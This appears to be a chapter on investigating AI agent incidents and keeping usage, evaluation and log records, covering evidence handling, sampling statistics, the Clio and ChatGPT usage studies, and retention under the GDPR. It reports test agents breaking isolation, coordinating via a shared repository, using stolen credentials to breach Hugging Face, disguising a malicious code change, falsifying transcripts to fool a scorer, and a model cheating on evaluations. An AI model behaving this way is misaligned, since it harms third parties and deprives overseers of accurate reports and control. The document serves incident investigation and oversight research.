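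Not all of this evidence belongs in the first report a developer sends out. Ezell and his co-authors would include the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted log in that report, and have the developer keep the complete logs and internal documents for investigators who ask. For a severe incident, investigators might also need supervised access to the model.

The EchoLeak case shows how much investigators can learn without the second set. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. From the public advisories, Ezell and his co-authors could tell that Copilot's software had neither filtered the email nor stopped the output. They couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or had distinguished the two and complied anyway. They also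 couldn't judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, because that requires the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the change log of the defences.

Unlike the aviation scheme, the framework's list of evidence leaves out what people did. Who received the alert, what they concluded and who approved the restart can matter as much as anything in the agent's log. The Hugging Face breach is a good example.

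### What the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they left each other messages in Artifactory, a software package repository they shared. They also reached the internet through it and used credentials they found exposed there. They were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July.

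Hugging Face investigated first, as the victim, without knowing who the intruder was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff used the log to work out the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company's fuller reconstruction, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into some 6,280 clusters. Much of its detail came from the agent's own logs, which the company was unusually lucky to recover from a code sandbox, whereas most victims will have only what their own servers recorded.

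Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model. The agents had worked through other people's accounts and public web services, so the obvious identifiers belonged to uninvolved parties.

OpenAI supplied the other half of the evidence on 20 July. Its responders had preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It also reported that its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's repository and the same storage account. The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because anyone might have picked them up. Three matches between the two companies' separate records made a strong case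 that neither company could have made alone. The case would have failed if OpenAI had deleted the stored files before copying them.

OpenAI then worked backwards. Its table of events begins on 20 April, with the first file an agent wrote to the repository, and includes the first message to other agents on 12 May. A table of human decisions would be just as informative. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to ExploitGym agents using the repository to exchange messages, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control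 of the repository. Yet OpenAI says the message board and its significance were not apparent at that time to the leaders responsible for incident response, and tests resumed on 7 July.

Some staff knew about the messages in June, but the people who needed to know in July did not. An agent's log can't show why, so an investigator would need the alert tickets, the shift handover notes, and the record of who approved the restart and on what evidence. OpenAI is still reviewing how it handles such signals, and the outside investigators were not asked to examine this.

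### What the outsiders could check

Those outsiders were two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

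For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could show how agents attacked but not how many declined to, because the search left those agents out. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any agent that had touched the message board. From those transcripts, METR could calculate that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board had joined the attack once it was under way. It still couldn't compare them with the tens of thousands of agents in the same tests, most of which never found the board.

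METR also tested whether its records were complete, using a method that any investigator with two overlapping records can copy. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Much of the rest was lost when the agents' containers (the sealed environments they ran in) reset, erasing recent history.

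With the transcripts, METR could explain the agents' motive better than the victim could have. OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to their test. METR found that many already had the answer because they had worked out how the flags were generated. These agents wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way, and they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. METR's explanation seems more convincing, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. The difference affects the remedy, because locking away the test answers would not have removed this motive.

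The agents were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test never ran the check they were worried about. They could have passed by submitting the flag. Only someone with both the agents' reasoning and the test's actual settings could have discovered this.

Greenblatt (2026) notes in his summary of the joint work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that OpenAI defined the period METR would investigate as 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the messages in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR attests that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where its report says so. OpenAI relied on outside advisers, such as the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the wider incident.

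Several questions stayed open:

| Question | What the reports establish | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did impossible tasks drive the agents to cheat? | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from these | Reruns of the same agents on tasks known to be solvable |
| Did training teach the behaviour? | OpenAI found rewarded cases of similar behaviour in training, and rising rates of it | Independent access to the training runs, and a comparison model trained without those rewards |
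| Why did many of the agents stop at once, early on 12 July? | METR suspects an outside process ended them | Logs from the system that starts and stops runs |
| Did any agent falsify its record in a way nobody noticed? | METR found only small, obvious tests | A second record of every command, kept out of the agents' reach |
| Would the early warnings have justified stopping? | OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response | The tickets and decisions of May to July, in the hands of someone outside the company |

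The question about training probably matters most for the next model, and so far only OpenAI has examined it. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what motives lay behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives. METR would like independent researchers to lead this work or at least review it. Tracing motives back to training requires the developer to save training records long before anyone suspects an incident.

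### Reruns, and the model that made the mistake

An agent's output varies from run to run, so one rerun proves very little. Suppose the web-browsing agent sends the port's form in 2% of runs under the original conditions. An investigator who repeats the run 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing it. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 150 runs.

Reruns are more useful for comparing explanations. The investigator might run the task 500 times with the port's page as the agent saw it, and 500 times without the sentence that recommends the form. If the agent sends the form in 40 of the runs with the sentence and 2 of the runs without it, the page was very probably part of the cause. The comparison only works if someone saved the page, the prompt, the settings and the model.

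After the breach, OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind. In preliminary experiments, giving models the software and system prompt it uses in its products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. That is good evidence that system factors contributed. But the comparison changed the software and the prompt together, so it can't show which one matters or whether a better prompt would have prevented the breach.

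METR could not run such tests on the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI had good reasons for doing so, and it kept the model's weights, as the October key practices later called for. But outsiders couldn't query the saved model, so it was no more useful to them than a deleted one. A developer should decide in advance who may run a quarantined model, on what isolated machine, and with whose approval.

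Besides the model, developers have to save the scaffolding, the classifiers and their thresholds, the tool versions and the random settings, because these all change, often without a new model name. An environment snapshot (a copy of the machine's files and settings at the time) captures most of these, but not the web pages the agent read.

### Which agent did it?

Many runs shared one credential for OpenAI's repository. This made installing software convenient, but the credential in a log entry showed only that some agent had acted. The agents made up names for themselves on the message board, but these didn't reliably identify them because an agent could type any name. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and another with the same task took a nearly identical name. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their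 third visit that it was an agent's name for itself.

A developer can avoid much of this by giving each run its own short-lived credential and number, and having the software attach the number to every request. The agent shouldn't be able to choose or change the number. When one agent hands work to another, the log should also record which run gave the instruction. About a third of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. An investigator who looked at each of these agents separately would have seen that it took part willingly, but not why.

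The order of events matters just as much when agents influence each other. If agent A posted a password at 14:02 and agent B used it at 14:03, B may have learned it from A. If B's clock is two minutes slow, its log puts the use at 14:01, and B appears to have found the password independently. METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct those in the time available. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Investigators don't have to make such estimates if the developer synchronises its clocks and records the time of every action in UTC.

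### The agent's own account

An agent's reasoning is often the best lead on its motive, but investigators still need to check it. Ezell and his co-authors warn that the written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the action. In one case METR describes, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look like routine maintenance.

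The transcript can also be false. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. These were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both findings can be true if the graders and monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received, but an overseer should ask which log they read.

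Tamper-resistant storage solves only part of this problem. If the developer stores a digital fingerprint of each log file elsewhere, it can detect any later edit, but not an entry that was false from the start. To catch a false entry, the developer needs a second record from a component the agent doesn't control, such as the network equipment or the machine that carries out the command. If the agent submits a form to a website, the website's record is better still, because its operator is independent of the developer and has no stake in the agent's task.

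It also matters when evidence is copied. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights on the machines that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. A nightly copy to storage the agents couldn't access would have removed most of the doubt.

Finally, investigators now need AI to read the evidence, and its summaries are also claims that need checking. METR's team used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, most of it presumably on work that people could not have done in six days. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They missed a large part of the data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In the case of the malicious code change, a second analysis agent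 suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. METR expects some errors remain. The two reports also have unresolved differences. For example, OpenAI counts 14 Hugging Face credentials in the batch an agent found on 10 July, while METR mentions two.

An investigator who uses AI analysts can limit the effect of their errors by saving their instructions and outputs, asking for the original passage behind each finding, and having a person read a random sample as well as the passages the software picked out. Using a model from a different family would help reduce bias, but few models may be available in an emergency. When Hugging Face sent its attack logs to commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own servers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the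 company.

### The first day

Stopping an incident tends to destroy evidence of it. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories and began to rebuild the affected machines. They had to act quickly because agents still had access, but each step changed or erased something that an investigator may want. One person on the team should therefore work only on preserving evidence, with the authority to delay a deletion by a few minutes when that is safe.

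The evidence that disappears soonest or is easiest for an agent to alter comes first below. This order assumes that the developer has already given each run a unique number and kept routine logs.

1. *In the first minutes*, cut the agents' network access and revoke their credentials, noting which ones and when. Pause the runs rather than ending them if the system allows it, and copy the memory and disk of each container before it resets. If harm is continuing and a pause won't stop it, end the runs and accept the loss.
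2. *Within the first hour*, suspend automatic deletion for every log that might matter, including logs at cloud providers and other suppliers. Routine retention periods keep running during an incident unless someone stops them.
3. Copy the activity logs, network logs and shared services, such as message stores and package caches, to storage that neither the agents nor the accounts they compromised can reach. Fingerprint the copies and record how far each machine's clock is off.
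4. *Within about three hours*, contact the owners of the systems the agents touched, by phone if possible. Give them the times, addresses, hostnames and account names to look for, and ask them to keep their own logs. Their retention period may be shorter than the developer's.
5. Save what the agents saw outside the company: the web pages, files and error messages, with the time of each copy. Material that agents left in public storage should come down quickly, but only after someone has copied it.
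6. *By the end of the working day*, save the exact model, system prompt, scaffolding, classifiers, tool versions, test settings and scorer. Lock the model away if necessary, and name the person who can authorise reruns.
7. Preserve neighbouring runs as well, including a random sample in which nothing seemed to go wrong. Without them, nobody can work out later what made the bad runs different.
8. Collect the alerts, tickets and messages that staff wrote before and during the incident, going back at least to the first related warning. Ask the people on call to write down what they knew and when, separately, before they compare notes.
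9. *Before the rebuild*, list what the team has, who collected it, what is missing and who could have altered it. Mark each statement about the cause as an observation, an inference or something an agent wrote.

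## Recording usage and evaluations so that research can rely on them

An incident team saves a random sample of uneventful runs to help explain one event. Researchers need the same kind of sample for broader questions, such as how often agents submit forms without authority and whether a new model does so more often than the last one. Researchers can't answer these questions from the bad runs alone. They also need to know the total number of runs, the rule that decided which ones were kept, and whether "unauthorised" meant the same thing in March as in January.

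### Two rates and a zero

Suppose product A has 30 incidents in 1 million agent-hours and product B has 10 in 100,000. A has three times as many incidents, but B's rate is over three times A's (100 per million agent-hours against 30). The counts are small, so chance could account for some of the difference. If incidents happen independently, a 95% interval for the ratio of B's rate to A's runs from about 1.5 to 7, so B's rate is very probably higher, but perhaps by only 50%.

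That comparison assumes both developers find the same share of their incidents. If A's monitors catch 25% of them and B's catch 90%, the real rates are about 120 and 111, and A is slightly worse. Comparing raw rates therefore penalises developers that monitor carefully. A rate meant for comparison needs to come with an estimate of the share of incidents missed, which a developer can get by staging incidents, as in the monthly test with 200 forms on dummy websites.

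A sample with no incidents also puts an upper limit on how often they occur. Suppose a researcher reads 3,000 randomly sampled runs and finds no unauthorised form. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample this size would contain none about 5% of the time (0.999^3000), so the result rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit. For a product with 100,000 runs a month, a rate at that limit could still mean 100 unauthorised forms every month. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 runs without an incident, which is three months of the product's use.

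The limit of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the reader, whether a person or a model, recognises every unauthorised form. If the reader spots only half of them, the limit from 3,000 clean runs rises to 1 in 500. Runs from the same customer also tend to resemble each other, so 100 runs from each of 30 customers provide less evidence about the rate than one run from each of 3,000 customers.

### What flagged runs leave out

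Suppose the team behind the web-browsing agent suspects that vague instructions cause the agent to submit unauthorised forms. They read 100 confirmed incidents and find a vague instruction in 70. To tell whether vagueness matters, they also need to know how often ordinary runs start from vague instructions, which the incident log doesn't show. If 70% of all form-submitting runs do, the incident rate is the same for vague and clear instructions. If only 20% do, the rate is about nine times as high for vague instructions.

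Flags also depend on what the monitor is good at detecting. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, showed this with Anthropic's own safety classifiers. They had a model rate how concerning a random sample of conversations were, then compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags, topic by topic. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a group that asked for a novel with extreme sex and violence. They also often missed translations of explicit text, and they wrongly flagged advice on job applications, harmless questions about network security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A researcher who used those flags to measure misuse would have missed many concerning conversations and counted some harmless ones. The percentages are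 approximate because the ratings used as ground truth also came from a model.

A developer can keep flagged and ordinary runs at different rates, provided it records the rates. Suppose monitors flag 10,000 of a month's 1 million runs. The developer keeps all of these and a random 10,000 of the other 990,000, or 1 in 99. Reviewers then find 500 harmful runs among the flagged ones and 5 among the rest. Each of those 5 stands for 99 runs, so about 495 harmful runs went unflagged. That brings the total to nearly 1,000, of which the monitors caught roughly half. The estimate is rough because it rests on five runs (the 95% interval for the unflagged harmful runs is about 160 to 1,160). It is possible only if the log records why each run was kept and with what probability. The rate may change during the year, for example from 1 in 99 to 1 in 20, and staff won't remember the change two years later.

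### Clio and its successors

Anthropic built Clio to study conversations that its staff shouldn't read. In the first study, Tamkin and colleagues drew a random sample of 1 million conversations from the free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, leaving out business customers. They used a model to describe an aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Software converted each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped descriptions with similar numbers. A model then wrote a title and summary for each group, and the system arranged thousands of groups into a hierarchy that analysts could browse.

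The system has four privacy layers. The first model leaves private details out of its answers. The system then drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. The model that writes the summaries also omits private details, and a final model deletes any group whose summary still reveals some. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data reached the final groups. In *CLIOPATRA*, however, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of the system on invented medical chats and found that private information could get through the layers.

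The study found that over 10% of conversations were about developing web and mobile applications, and that elder care came up unusually often in Japanese conversations. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe common uses. It is much less useful for rare ones, because a single case of extreme misuse never forms a group. The version that protects privacy best is therefore unsuitable for finding offenders. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

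Anthropic has since used the method for a series of reports. For the first Economic Index, on how people use Claude for work, it took about a million conversations from one week and kept only the work-related ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic reports that a later study of its coding agent covered about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The June 2026 Economic Index breaks results out by product and month and changes the method in other ways. Such changes can improve a series but make earlier and later results harder to compare, because a reader can't tell a change in how people use Claude from a change in how Anthropic counts. The usual fix is to label one fixed set of old conversations under both the old and the new definitions and publish the difference.

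In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies with Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the questions itself. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that over half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, and that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters. The Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude's tone was warm, though a study like this can't show which caused the other.

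The outsiders received only group descriptions, counts and percentages. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says that staff reviewed every group first and changed or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study, mostly because a description revealed how users had got around safeguards. Anthropic could check for privacy and accuracy but had no right to suppress inconvenient findings. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the published groups. They identified none, but did link one group to a popular open-source project.

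The three groups could not open a conversation to check whether Claude had described it correctly. This is a serious gap, since Anthropic admits that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and it removed one question from the Oxford results for that reason. The researchers had first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read, but people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that worked there went wrong on real Claude traffic. The 94% accuracy figure applies to the topic of a conversation, so it doesn't show how accurate Claude was on judgements such as "consequential". The Stanford result may well be right, but it would be much more convincing if someone outside Anthropic read a few hundred conversations under strict conditions.

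### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used categories chosen in advance. The team sampled about 1.1 million conversations from OpenAI's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, took one message from each, and had a model classify it by topic, by purpose and by whether it was for work. The model was also given the ten messages before each sampled one, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. A separate tool removed personal details before the model processed the messages, and no researcher read them. To relate usage to people's jobs, the team sent pre-approved queries to a data clean room, a closed system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

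"How People Use ChatGPT" found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up about 77% of conversations. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%.

The researchers sampled the messages carefully. Their data came from a table that was itself a sample, taken at a rate that had changed over time, so they reweighted the messages to match exact daily totals that OpenAI had counted separately. For a subset of about 130,000 users, they drew two samples, one in proportion to the number of messages each user sent and one with at most six messages per user. The two methods can give very different results. If one programmer sends 1,000 messages about code and nine cooks send 10 each about recipes, 92% of the messages are about code, but only 10% of the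 users sent them.

The study leaves out people who declined to share their chats for training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who weren't logged in, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. These exclusions are mostly harmless for a study of economic value, but without the banned accounts it can't show how common misuse is. The 1.9% for personal matters may also be too low if people delete those conversations more often than other ones, which nobody outside OpenAI can test.

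Outsiders can test part of the method because the paper includes most of its classification prompts and the team published the labels its classifiers gave to 100,000 WildChat messages. The team also used WildChat to compare the classifiers with human judges, so the trouble Anthropic's partners had with that dataset could have affected OpenAI too. The size of the study is also hard to determine. OpenAI's announcement describes 1.5 million conversations, which probably refers to a second sample of 1.58 million messages.

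The 4.2% for programming is a share of all ChatGPT messages, while the 33% that Chatterji and colleagues quote for Claude is a share of conversations about work. Among ChatGPT's work messages alone, technical help, which includes programming, fell from 18% to just over 10% in the year to July 2025. Most of the gap therefore remains when the two figures are put on a similar base. Chatterji and colleagues think the two products also attract different users, which seems right. They add that programmers may have moved to coding tools, whose traffic the study doesn't cover.

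This comparison was possible because both companies described the denominators they used. The underlying numbers are harder to check. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel of Stanford says of the companies' reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate" them. She co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations gathered outside the companies. Such collections let anyone read the chats behind a number, but their samples are unrepresentative if the people who share their chats differ from those who don't.

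### Keeping more than the score

In an evaluation, the developer controls the sampling by choosing the tasks and the number of runs. The usual problem comes later, when someone wants to know what a score meant but the score is the only record left of the evaluation.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

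| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The runs that remain are no longer a fair sample, which is the flagged-run problem in reverse.

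If METR had kept only a pass or a fail for each task, it could have published just one row of that table, and nobody could have worked out the others. With transcripts, a later reader can recount the results after deciding that a trick METR allowed was cheating, or that one it penalised was a legitimate shortcut. METR's detection can't have been perfect, so even the 11.3 hours may change when someone runs a better detector over the old transcripts.

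Developers also have to keep the settings of each evaluation. METR thinks that the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. If a developer rewords a task between testing two models, a drop in cheating could come from the new wording. Developers have to keep the original environment too, because cheating often exploits a bug in it. A researcher who has that environment can confirm that the bug existed, fix it, and run the old and new models on the repaired version. If the developer keeps only the repaired version, researchers can't produce new scores that are comparable with the old ones.

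Definitions change for good reasons too. In the test with a password planted in a configuration file, the agent failed 7 of the 200 runs because it queried the live database. A year later the developer might decide that the agent fails as soon as it tries the password, whether or not the query goes through. Someone can rescore all 200 runs in an afternoon and continue the series if the transcripts remain, but has to start a new series if only the scores do. So besides the transcript, settings and environment, the developer should store the hidden tests, the version of the scorer, and any label that a person or a model added, with the reason for it.

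METR's case also shows a limit on what outsiders can do with good records. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's staff had to approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information.

### When a model labels the transcripts

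When a model labels transcripts for research, its mistakes distort low rates most, as with the form-submitting runs, but researchers can correct for them. If the model correctly labels a share *s* of the real cases and wrongly labels a share *f* of the others, the true rate is (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). For example, if it labels 5% of all runs as cheating, including 80% of the runs with cheating and 2% of those without, the true rate is 0.03 / 0.78, or about 3.8%. To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to read a random sample of transcripts, including ones the model labelled as fine.

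These error rates can change from one model to the next, which is worse than a constant error. Suppose an older and a newer model each cheat in 10% of runs, and the labeller catches 90% of the older model's cheating but only 60% of the newer model's, because the newer model hides it better. Ignoring false accusations, the measured rate falls from 9% to 6%, and the newer model looks more honest. METR has a similar worry. It is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and says it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A developer should therefore have people check a fresh sample for every new model, and keep their labels for as long as it keeps the transcripts.

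The wording of the question given to the labeller can also produce the finding. Anthropic warned its research partners that if they asked Claude for a criticism of every conversation, it would always find one, however small. Claude's descriptions also tend towards the harshest reading, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic's guidance recommends offering an explicit "nothing notable" answer, using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the free-form groups only to learn what each category contains. Two runs of Anthropic Insights on the same data produce different groups, so a group's size is a poor measure of how common something is.

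Checking a labeller against known facts helps, but a correlation alone doesn't show that its estimates are accurate. For its study of coding sessions, METR has Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and compares that with the time the session took. To test the estimates, METR compared some with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they correlated. This shows that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but its estimates could still be consistently too high or too low. If every estimate were exactly double the true time, the correlation would be perfect, but the calculated time saved would be far too high. METR's results are preliminary, and its full write-up may deal with this.

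### Public incident databases as data

Researchers without access to a developer's records often turn to the AI Incident Database, which anyone can download. It was modelled on aviation's shared accident records, which help the whole industry avoid repeating failures. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents it held in March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports, and concluded that the database does not serve this purpose for AI.

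The main reason is that the entries come from news articles, almost all in English, which volunteers submit and editors review. News outlets favour surprising or controversial events, and a few prolific contributors also influence which incidents are recorded. Seven incidents concern police use of one gunshot-detection product, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this reflects the interests of a small team of editors. The number of articles attached to an incident doesn't measure public attention either. One contributor reported stopping when further articles offered nothing new or when time ran out.

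Journalists also rarely see inside the system. When a Tesla on Autopilot hits a parked fire truck, they can report the crash but usually can't tell whether the cameras missed the truck or the software detected it and failed to brake. The companies could supply such details, and since 2023 the database's editors have tagged official company responses. Of the 163 reports with this tag, only 5 met the database's own definition of a response, and none of the 5 had enough technical detail to learn from. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, lawmakers and other parties, or remarks a spokesperson had made to a journalist.

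Richards and colleagues mention one exception, the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. Regulators investigated it and published their findings, and another researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk from the public reports. Researchers can therefore learn more about causes from one public investigation than from hundreds of news stories, and a developer that wants others to learn from its failures should publish at that level of detail.

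The database is better evidence about how companies and the public react. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in almost 45% of incidents, so it was clear who should answer for it, yet these made up only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them involving deepfakes, drew more reaction from lawmakers and the public. Richards and colleagues caution that such patterns describe the database and may not hold for AI incidents in general. The response figures also cover only 48 incidents.

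Even the number of incidents depends on editorial choices. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by people who maintain the database, describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as one for each family, and it has no clear start or end date. A translation tool that makes the same offensive mistake for thousands of people raises the same problem of counting. The editors proposed filing such repeats as "variants" of one incident. Developers could do the same in their own logs. They could also separate known causes from those that are only likely or possible, as one of the database's classification schemes does.

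Better developer records would fill many of these gaps, but not all of them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that a developer that releases a model's weights can't observe many of the incidents that follow, because the model runs on other people's machines. The paper calls for reporting to cover every company in the chain from developer to user, and notes that no standards yet exist for what an AI incident report should contain.

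## Setting retention periods, access and limits on reuse

Researchers would like to keep records for years, while privacy staff would like to delete them within weeks. A developer can settle part of this disagreement by calculating how long investigations need the records, which depends on how late it discovers its incidents.

### How long a log has to last

Suppose a developer finds half of its remaining undiscovered incidents every 45 days, so a share of 2^(−*t*/45) is still undiscovered after *t* days. If the developer deletes each log after 30 days, it will discover 63% of incidents only after their logs are gone. If it keeps each log for 180 days, that share falls to 6%.

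| Retention period | Incidents whose log is gone at discovery | Size of the store |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 1 month of logs |
| 60 days | 40% | 2 months |
| 90 days | 25% | 3 months |
| 180 days | 6% | 6 months |
| 365 days | 0.4% | 12 months |

The investigation objective should include the share *p* of investigations in which staff can accept finding no log. Logs then have to be kept for 45 × log₂(1/*p*) days, which is about 150 days for 10% and 195 for 5%. Staff should add a few days, since a log can expire between the discovery of an incident and the order to stop deletion.

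The 45-day figure is harder to get right because staff estimate it from the delays in past incidents. This makes the estimate too short, since it leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet. A short retention period makes the bias worse. If a developer deletes transcripts after 30 days, its staff can't search them for older incidents, so nearly all the delays they know of are under a month and 30 days seems long enough. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were able to discover incidents 55 days to seven months after they happened because they still had the transcripts.

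Assuming a constant halving time is also too simple. Suppose half the incidents are easy to find, with a halving time of 5 days, and the other half are hard, with a halving time of 200 days. The median delay is then only about 20 days, well below 45. Yet a log kept for 180 days would be deleted before 27% of incidents were found, and nearly all of those would be the hard ones. A developer should therefore calculate this separately for each kind of incident, or at least look at its longest delays as well as the median.

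### What longer retention costs

Storing text is cheap. If a developer's agents complete 10 million runs a day, each run produces a megabyte of text, and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, then keeping 30 days of logs costs $6,000 a month and keeping 180 days costs $36,000. Including screenshots could multiply these figures by a hundred, and cost might then determine how long the developer keeps its logs.

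Privacy and the risk of theft are usually more important. Each extra month of retention adds the same number of conversations to the store, but preserves the logs of fewer incidents than the month before. Extending retention from 30 to 60 days preserves the logs of another 23 incidents in every hundred, while extending it from 150 to 180 days adds fewer than 4. A thief who copies the whole store gets six times as much from a 180-day log as from a 30-day one. A short retention period does not limit the loss if the thief stays undetected and copies each day's log as it arrives.

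The right period also depends on whose data is in the log. The best-known incidents of 2026 happened in developers' own tests, and test transcripts contain few customer secrets. A developer can therefore keep them for a year or more with little risk to anyone's privacy, and keep customers' conversations for much less time. Some test transcripts need more care because the agents visited live websites and may have collected personal data there. Where a statute sets a minimum period, as the EU will for high-risk systems, the developer can't choose a shorter one.

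### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any information about an identifiable person. A prompt can qualify even if it contains no name.

Under *purpose limitation*, in Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what a company should consider when it judges compatibility without the person's consent or a law that permits the new use:

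- the link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, such as whether it concerns health;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or *pseudonymisation*, which means replacing names with codes.

*Data minimisation*, in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, limits personal data to what the purpose requires. *Storage limitation*, in Article 5(1)(e), lets a company keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The regulation gives no number of days, so a company has to derive the period from its purpose. Writing an objective for each record gives a developer most of what it needs to do this. A developer that keeps everything because it might be useful someday has no basis for setting a period.

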